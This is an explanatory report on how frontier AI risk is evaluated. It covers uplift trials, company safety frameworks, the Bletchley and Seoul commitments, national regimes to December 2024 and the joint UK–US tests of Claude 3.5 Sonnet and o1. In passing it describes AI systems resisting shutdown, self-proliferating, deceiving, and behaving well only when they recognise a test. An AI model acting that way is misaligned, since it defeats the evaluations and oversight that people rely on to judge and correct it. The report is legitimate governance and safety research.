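# Evaluating the risks of frontier AI: why no jurisdiction had transparent, reliable methods by the end of 2024, and what has been built since

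## What a transparent and reliable risk evaluation would require

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. A frontier model has no fixed purpose. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then finds out what it can do largely by trying it, and some abilities are discovered only after release.

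A frontier AI model that can explain a student's biology homework may also be able to help somebody plan an attack with a pathogen, and one that can repair software may be able to break into a network. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall it. Governments therefore want to test these models early. From 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes (AISIs), state bodies that test advanced AI, and began to base policy on pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its public release.

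"Testing" here covers several activities that people often confuse. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Safeguard testing measures whether the refusals, filters and account checks around the model hold. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, separates the two by recording whether the model answers, regardless of what it knows. Confusing them makes a model look safer than it is. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about developers who publish only the scores of models with safeguards switched on. Such a model can look harmless until someone bypasses the safeguards.

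A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and a capability evaluation is only one of its inputs. An audit covers the company as well as the model. A qualified outsider examines records, technology and claims, and gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate and the practices meet a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to understand, so publication alone cannot show whether a developer deserves trust. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that practice in other industries.

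### From a test to a decision

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches certain levels, called capability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a process in which developers model the threats, use them to set thresholds, and then design evaluations that show when a model is getting close to one. Several steps lead from the threat model to a release decision, and each depends on an assumption that the evaluation cannot check.

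The standard example is whether a model gives a novice uplift towards a biological weapon. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already have.

A risk evaluation starts with a threat model, which states who could cause which harm and by what steps. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise a pathogen from the most dangerous tier of the US government's list. The example assumes that such people are stopped by a lack of specialised laboratory technique. If the real obstacle is getting hold of materials, good advice on technique changes little. The choice of actor matters just as much. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting,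 organised groups can turn the same information into action, and insiders get past the checks altogether. There is also no agreed definition of a "novice". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, required at least one college-level course in the life sciences but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in them, which would have ruled out some of the people in STREAM's example.

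Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the next link is a proxy task they can measure. It might be a set of written questions about experiments that have gone wrong, an attack plan that experts grade, or ordinary laboratory work. Written tests are cheap, but relying on them means assuming that good answers on paper lead to good results in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that checked this directly. People with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, some with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and others with the internet alone. Such trials are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind, notes that most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.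 Hands-on trials are also slow, expensive and ethically constrained, as *BioTIER* points out, so developers fall back on written tests. The biosecurity review warns against comparing uplift figures across these methods.

Testers then use prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A score therefore reflects both the model and the testers' effort. Evaluators have to assume that they tried at least as hard as an attacker would, and that the model did not hold back because it recognised a test.

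A score can't be interpreted without a comparison. In the STREAM specimen, human novices get 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test, and the evaluators commit in advance to treating a lower score from the model as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. On an easy test like this, a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so it calls for more testing.

The result of a human trial can depend on the baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with ordinary internet search, while OpenAI's threshold for this risk refers to the tools available in 2021. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's model with Kimi K3, which was already available, to measure the risk its release would add. A model could give no uplift over Kimi K3 but a great deal over the tools of 2021. The Beam trial was also small, with one marked outlier, no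 laboratory work and no statistically significant result, yet the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A trial with these limitations can miss a real effect, so its failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

The Amazon study also shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule. Experts graded attack plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which participants had used the model. Plans written with the model sometimes matched expert level on one criterion, the quality of instruction. But only the radiological plans met the main criterion, a statistically confirmed improvement over public tools. Someone has to choose between these criteria before seeing the results.

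Next, the evaluators compare the score with the capability threshold, which is usually defined in words rather than numbers. A model reaches Anthropic's lower biological threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic acknowledged "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold. The acknowledgement appeared in the April 2026 system card for one of its models, a published report on the model's tests, safeguards and known risks. A numerical benchmark does not remove the difficulty. In Anthropic's expert trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under a preset signal of 2. The samples were small and the figures were reported without confidence intervals,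 so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be noise.

Those are also ratios of marks for written protocols, which is some way from risk. Anterola and colleagues write risk as

$$\text{Risk} = N \times P \times H$$

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm if it does. P is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the stages before. Take some invented figures: a 50% chance of a sound plan, a 2% chance of then producing the agent and a 10% chance of then releasing it effectively. P is 0.1%. A model that makes the plan certain to be sound doubles P to 0.2%, while one that lifts production from 2% to 20% multiplies it by ten. So a model can top every test of planning and leave the overall danger small, for as long as the physical stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues think those barriers are eroding, and they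 add that the simple product understates the risk where an attacker has several routes through a stage.

Analysts can check such estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and records of known vulnerabilities. They have almost no comparable evidence for biological attacks, since sophisticated modern ones have effectively never happened. The stage-by-stage figures remain structured expert guesses, and as of July 2026 Anterola and colleagues could not derive a defensible common threshold from them.

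The last step is the decision, where two developers can respond to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 while saying that it had no definitive evidence. The Beam report counted an equally inconclusive result, as one input among several, towards a finding of low added risk. These decisions differ in where they place the burden of proof, which no evaluation can settle.

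### What drug and aircraft regulators have

Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. In all four of these older industries, the state defines acceptable risk, and the law requires companies to prove that their products stay within it. The US aviation regulator's target is a probability of critical system failure below one in a billion flight hours. Drug makers must run clinical trials that show benefits greater than harms. Doctors and companies continue to report side effects after a drug goes on sale, and these reports eventually reveal errors in the original estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse or revoke a licence.

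AI in 2024 had no equivalent of the agreed endpoint, the record of failures or the regulator with power to refuse approval. Companies set their own limits and states tested what companies chose to hand over, which Behrens and Özcan call an "inversion" of normal practice. Part of the problem is that a general-purpose model has either no intended use or thousands, which makes it hard to write exact rules for testing it. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes an EU specification for diagnostic tests for diseases such as HIV, which fixes how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople perform them, and what result counts as a pass. The rules can be that exact because a diagnostic test has one intended use. The research group Convergence Analysis concluded in its 2024 review of AI regulation that the tools to evaluate the safety of advanced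 models properly did not yet exist.

The comparison can be too hard on AI. Drug regulation took its modern form only after the thalidomide disaster of the 1950s and 1960s, and not every mature regime relies on numbers. Britain's nuclear regulator has no universal threshold and mostly judges each plant on its own safety case, asking whether the operator has cut risk as far as is feasible. This approach depends on the regulator's power to withhold a licence.

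### Five conditions

A jurisdiction has a transparent and reliable way to evaluate frontier AI if it meets these conditions:

1. Legal authority to evaluate. The state, or an auditor working under its rules, can demand the model and the information it needs. Otherwise the developer decides what outsiders see and for how long.
2. A published method. Outsiders can read the threat model, the kind of test, the elicitation and the threshold, and can object to them.
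3. Valid and repeatable results. The test measures what its users take it to measure, which is validity, and a second team gets the same answer, which is reliability.
4. Disclosed findings. The public learns what the evaluators found, including the unwelcome parts.
5. A consequence for release. A bad result obliges someone to add safeguards, delay the model or withhold it.

A published method and disclosed findings make a regime transparent, and repeatability makes it reliable. Authority and consequence make evaluation something a government does rather than reads about. As a practical check on repeatability, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them.

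Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy their whole standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, because the standard covers only reporting. Conversely, a state laboratory with classified knowledge of pathogens could run an excellent test and publish nothing, so the public would have to trust the result without seeing the evidence. A statute can give an agency full power to inspect models before anyone knows what the agency should measure. And if no rule prevents it, a developer can disclose an alarming result in full and still release the model the next day.

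A valid objection to the second and fourth conditions is that, in biology, the best test questions are dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as an AISI, and publish that body's statement about them. This preserves a good deal of transparency, provided that the body is independent. Threat models often get less outside scrutiny than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 25% for third-party validation of its risk models because the company's own advisory group approves them.

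### The joint statement of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of state testing bodies, named six aspects of risk assessment in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (20 November 2024). Assessments should be actionable, so that results feed directly into safeguards, for example through tolerance levels that the assessors define in advance. They should be transparent in method and results "to the greatest extent possible", with allowance for safety, privacy and commercial secrets. They should be comprehensive, covering a broad range of real harms by a variety of methods and making claims that evidence could refute. They should be multistakeholder, so that industry, academia, civil society and government all take part. They should also be iterative, repeated at regular intervals before and after release, and reproducible, with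 enough documentation for independent evaluators to replicate them, again "to the extent possible".

Much of what the six aspects cover overlaps with the five conditions, especially on openness and repeatability. However, they omit legal authority to evaluate, and nothing in the text obliges anyone to hold back a model. The text sets aims, but a laboratory could not run a test from it because it specifies no threat model, task or passing score, and each member "retain[s] flexibility" to conduct and adapt assessments as it sees fit. The institutes committed to building on the six aspects "to establish a shared scientific basis for risk assessments", which they did not yet claim to have.

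## How testing became the basis of AI policy, 2023 to mid-2024

Eighteen months before the institutes issued their joint statement, testing AI models for catastrophic abilities was still mainly a research proposal. Developers measured bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few tests covered risks on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. By the end of May 2024, the British and American governments had set up institutes to work on such tests, and 16 companies had promised to say in advance which risks they would not accept.

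### The proposals of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) made the case for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper starts from the fact that training can produce abilities that nobody intended and that can stay hidden. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. A developer who doesn't look for a dangerous ability may therefore release a model that has it without knowing.

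"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, which the paper defines as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe political disruption. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting being shut down. The paper lists nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's systems, earns money and runs copies of itself. Its rule of thumb is to assume misuse or misalignment and ask whether the model's abilities would then be enough for extreme harm. Evaluators then don't have to predict what users will want, but they still need a good threat model to judge what is enough, and the paper's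 list of limitations includes threat models that nobody has thought of.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate a model throughout its life. Before a large training run, the developer would test weaker models and try to forecast what the new one would do. It would then test the new model at intervals during training, before release (with time for outside researchers and auditors) and after release, when users find applications the developer had not anticipated. A sufficiently bad result would delay or pause the training run. They also asked policymakers to mandate external audits and to state in regulation that companies should not deploy models posing extreme risks. Two of the five conditions, legal authority and a consequence for release, were thus part of the idea from the start.

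The paper by Shevlane and colleagues also raised many of the later objections to testing. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on smaller models miss them. If developers train a model to pass the tests, or the questions leak into its training data, the score no longer indicates risk. The paper compares deliberately training to the test to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. It suggests keeping some tests private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the method. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that too much faith in evaluations would give companies a false sense of security and lead them to deploy risky models.

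There was little practice to draw on. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned the argument into a plan for regulators. Seven of them had also worked on the earlier paper. They described three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate like other software:

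- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes jumped (researchers dispute how real these jumps are). Users then add to a released model's abilities with better prompts, extra training and tools.
- Safeguards on a released model can fail, because users keep looking for ways around them and the developer may not know every ability that needs guarding.
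- Models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Together, these problems undermine the usual approach of regulating AI by its use, such as in hospitals or policing. By the time someone finds the dangerous ability, people beyond regulators' reach may already have the model. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators had to act earlier and needed safety standards, visibility into developers' work and a way to enforce compliance. Visibility could come from disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The enforcement options they considered ranged from voluntary certification to fines to requiring a government licence to deploy, or even develop, a model. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified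 if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale.

The standards were the weak point. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" to put them into practice. They therefore wanted governments to invest in evaluation methods soon, and warned that premature rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change. They also warned that regulators with too little expertise could end up serving the industry they oversaw.

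Specialists broadly supported testing. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), pre-deployment risk assessment and dangerous capability evaluation shared the highest average, 1.9. The ranking deserves little weight, though, because support was high overall. The average across the whole list was 1.39, and seven practices, including third-party audits, each had the agreement of 98% of respondents. The researchers had also picked the participants, for their expertise in AI safety and governance. The low score for notifying a state body before deployment is more telling. It was 0.9, among the five lowest, so the experts were keener on companies testing their models than on companies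 telling the government before releasing them.

### Bletchley Park and the first institutes

The British government brought the subject to heads of government at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

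On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading companies, without China, went further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge safety. The agreed wording was softer, with governments acting under their existing legal frameworks and sharing results where they could do so safely. No developer took on a duty to hand over a model.

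Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, turning a temporary government taskforce into a more permanent body. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. In February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

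The institute was not a regulator, and developers would still decide whether to release their systems, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only selected results. It offered these as early warnings of potential harm and did not certify any system as safe. This was a reasonable design for a new scientific body, but it meant that the institute's findings could not bind developers' release decisions and that outsiders would lack much of the information about methods they needed to check its work.

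The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published just before the Seoul summit in May, did include headline results from tests in April on cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. The models tested were already publicly available, so the results could not have informed the decision to release them. The institute also made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use and examine. By then it had more than 30 technical staff, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had worked on both of the 2023 proposals while at OpenAI.

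The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the American institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The institute's initial tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and to provide environments in which researchers could evaluate risks. It supported the work that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had assigned to the department. As the Seoul summit opened, the department released a strategy for the institute and announced plans for a global network of such bodies. That network issued the joint statement six months later.

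### What companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai also signed at Seoul, although China had not joined the testing statement at Bletchley.

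Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what they promised about thresholds:

1. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it had decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
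2. It would assess whether a model had breached a threshold and monitor how close the model was to doing so.
3. It would state in advance what it would do on reaching a threshold, and would develop and deploy the model further only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below it.
4. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

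On paper, the fourth promise can affect whether a model is released, but the company defines the threshold, runs the assessment and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may express the threshold as a capability, an estimate of risk, a set of safeguards or a deployment context, so two frameworks may not be comparable. The text requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do this. Companies could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit. In the government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

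The deadline matters when judging 2024, because a company that had published nothing by 31 December was still on time. Many companies did publish policies. METR (2025), the testing nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, examined nine additional company policies in March 2025 and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

On the summit's second day, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI's help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

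### How a safety framework works

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when Google DeepMind published its first, a few days before the Seoul summit. METR looks for four components in these frameworks: capability thresholds, security for the model's weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 took its structure from the safety levels of biological laboratories. The capabilities it tracked included help with biological weapons. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Anthropic then had to make the model's weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal, and strengthen the protections against misuse before release. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. Under the October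 2024 version, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic first applied third-level protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none was critical. An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the leadership. Because release depended on the ratings after safeguards, OpenAI could release a highly capable model if it wrongly believed the safeguards worked.

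Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Its tests were meant to warn the company before a model reached one of these levels, so the company aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training progress. After a warning, the company would plan security and deployment safeguards. Under later versions of the framework, internal governance councils approve these plans.

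All three companies have since revised these rules. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic made the biggest changes in February 2026, when it introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

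The argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. But a pause that depends on having a lead offers the least protection when the race is closest. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a developer who learned it was falling behind might sacrifice safety to catch up. The Seoul text allowed companies to make such a revision as long as they published their reasons.

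### Early warnings that the tests were not ready

Two months before the Seoul summit, Time published *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024), a report on the people who would have to do the testing. Henshall visited METR, which then had 20 employees and had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations.

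METR was testing whether models could copy themselves and act without supervision. The researchers put as much effort into elicitation as they could, and the models of early 2024 still did badly. If a model falls far short of the dangerous ability even with this much help, evaluators can be fairly confident that it and a slightly stronger model would be safe to release in that respect. This inference is sound, and it is probably the best counterexample to the claim that nobody could evaluate anything in 2024. But it requires a wide margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, and Barnes expected METR to become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

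Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said, "The evals are not ready." Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer of the US institute, said that the community did not yet know how to evaluate models systematically. Tejal Patwardhan, of the OpenAI team that develops safety tests, spoke of "promising signals" at an early stage. All three worked for organisations that had committed to testing, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

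Critics outside these organisations were harsher. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Henshall that governments should not base policy on such early results, because companies could use them to justify continued dangerous development. He also pointed out that evaluators had no right to access models and risked losing the access they had if they were critical. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, thought the focus on testing distracted from laws that would make companies liable for damage. In May he nevertheless welcomed the Seoul commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation.

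Barnes accepted much of this. She agreed that it would be best to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the risks better, but without such a halt she thought a flawed published plan was better than none, since others could improve it. In March 2024 Meta, Cohere and Mistral had no such plan, and the leaders of Meta and Cohere thought the risks METR tested for were far-fetched. All three companies later signed at Seoul. Painter doubted that the tests would be accurate enough within the next year, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

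## What each jurisdiction had in place in December 2024

At the end of 2024 a company could launch a frontier model in the United States or Britain without letting any government test it. In China, a public chatbot needed a security assessment first, but the assessment was mostly about politically or socially unacceptable answers. The European Union had a law requiring evaluations of the most capable models, but the requirement did not yet apply.

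Two publications on AI regulation stopped short of saying that no jurisdiction had a transparent and reliable method for evaluating frontier AI. *AI Safety Evaluations*, a review of regulation, found that most existing rules had yet to incorporate capability evaluations, which leaves room for exceptions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* called for "new tools, methods and institutions" to evaluate frontier systems effectively, which does not imply that none existed. Whether the broader claim holds therefore depends on what each jurisdiction had in place.

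### The United States: reports to the government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required AI developers to report to the Department of Commerce under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the model's performance in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

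The general threshold was high for 2024. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights, with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under half the threshold. For models above the threshold, the government could demand the developer's results but not the model. The order did not require the Commerce Department to publish anything and gave no official the power to stop a release. The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the rule by the end of the year. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

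NIST published its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in July 2024. Its seven objectives range from anticipating how people might misuse a model, to measuring the risk and managing it before release, to being open about it afterwards. A developer could use the draft to organise its work, but it was voluntary and set no passing score.

On 29 August, the US institute announced voluntary agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would let it test major new models before and after release. These went further than the voluntary commitments to internal and external red-teaming that, according to TIME, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had made to the White House the year before. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties, but the governor vetoed it in September.

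### Britain and the European Union

The UK institute had no statutory powers either, but it had said more than most about how it worked. A February 2024 paper described four techniques: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, trials of human uplift, and tests of models acting as agents, which use software tools over many steps. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, then let outsiders run tests of the same general kind. Users supply a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. The Americans built their own hacking tests on Inspect.

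Inspect contributes to a published method, but it is closer to a testing tool than a safety standard. Two teams can use it to run the same test, but they still have to decide which threat the test represents and what score would be alarming. The AI Safety Institute kept many of its own tasks private. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by December. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the AI Safety Institute to become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation.

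In the EU, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models were to apply only from August 2025. In December 2024, experts were still drafting the code of practice that would explain how to meet those duties, and the Act had not yet led to any government evaluation of a frontier model.

### China's content tests

China's rules were the clearest counterexample to the claim. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Regulators can inspect the service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms to them and provide technical help. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of services that complete the process, and had counted 302 by the end of 2024.

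A technical document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out the assessment. Its main numerical requirements are:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
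- It draws at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- It draws at least 300 from another bank of at least 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. No Western government had published such exact pass marks for a general-purpose model. China also barred companies from launching a service to the public until they had completed the process.

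The samples are also reasonably large. If a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, the standard error on 1,000 randomly drawn questions is about one percentage point. But the companies write the question banks, so a second team with its own bank could get a different result from the same model. The average can also hide a serious weakness. For some of the listed risks, the bank needs only 20 questions, about 1% of the minimum total, so a model could get all of those wrong and still pass comfortably.

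The subjects of the questions matter more for frontier risk. Eight of the 31 risks concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, individuals' rights, and services that need accurate answers, such as medical information. The introduction to TC260-003 warns companies about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and about the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it includes no test for these capabilities, and under the 95% refusal rule a model gets credit for refusing a question about pathogens, regardless of its capabilities.

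The regulator did not publish the companies' scores either, so an outsider could learn that a service had completed the process, but not whether it had scored 91% or 99%.

### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Canada

Singapore had a good claim to transparency. It launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and made the code public in 2023. A company using AI Verify answers questions about its processes and runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The original tests suit ordinary predictive models, such as one that decides who gets a loan, but not large language models. In May 2024, Singapore added a separate toolkit for these, Project Moonshot, which includes benchmarks and red-teaming tools.

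Singapore is stronger on published methods than most of the other jurisdictions because anyone can inspect its toolkits' code and repeat a test. But companies choose whether to use the toolkits and what to publish, and a bad result has no consequences for them. A fairness test for a lending model also does not show whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack.

Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 and published guides to evaluation and red-teaming through it in September. South Korea opened its institute in November and on 26 December passed a general AI law that would take effect in 2026. Canada also launched an institute in November. The UK's AI Safety Institute had announced a partnership with it in May, to share expertise and let staff move between the two. Canada's proposed AI law was still before Parliament. None of the three countries had published a government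 test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities by the end of the year.

### How Britain and America tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The most open government evaluations of 2024 were two that the American and British institutes ran jointly. In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both reports describe the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and many of the testers' mistakes.

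The institutes had access to each model for a limited period before release and gave the company their first findings in that time, but they published their results only after release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and the full results appeared four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and UK AISI dates its account of the test to 18 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but describes them as "not included in this report", so someone reading it on release day would not have learned the results.

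For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. The testing software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model generated a command, the software ran it in an isolated virtual computer, and the output went back to the model, until the model finished or reached the step limit. Before the main test, staff tried the agent on a separate set of tasks, read the logs and fixed prompts and tools that were limiting its performance. They also tested older models for comparison, including the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

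This table gives the main scores. "Best other model" means the best of the comparison models in that report.

| Test | Upgraded Claude (November) | Best other model | o1 (December) | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 public hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
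| MLAgentBench: improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

For the hacking tasks, the score is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are averages over attempts. The table gives two figures where the report's summary and detailed results differ.

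#### Biology

Only the Americans published biology results. The British institute tested both models in this area and withheld its findings.

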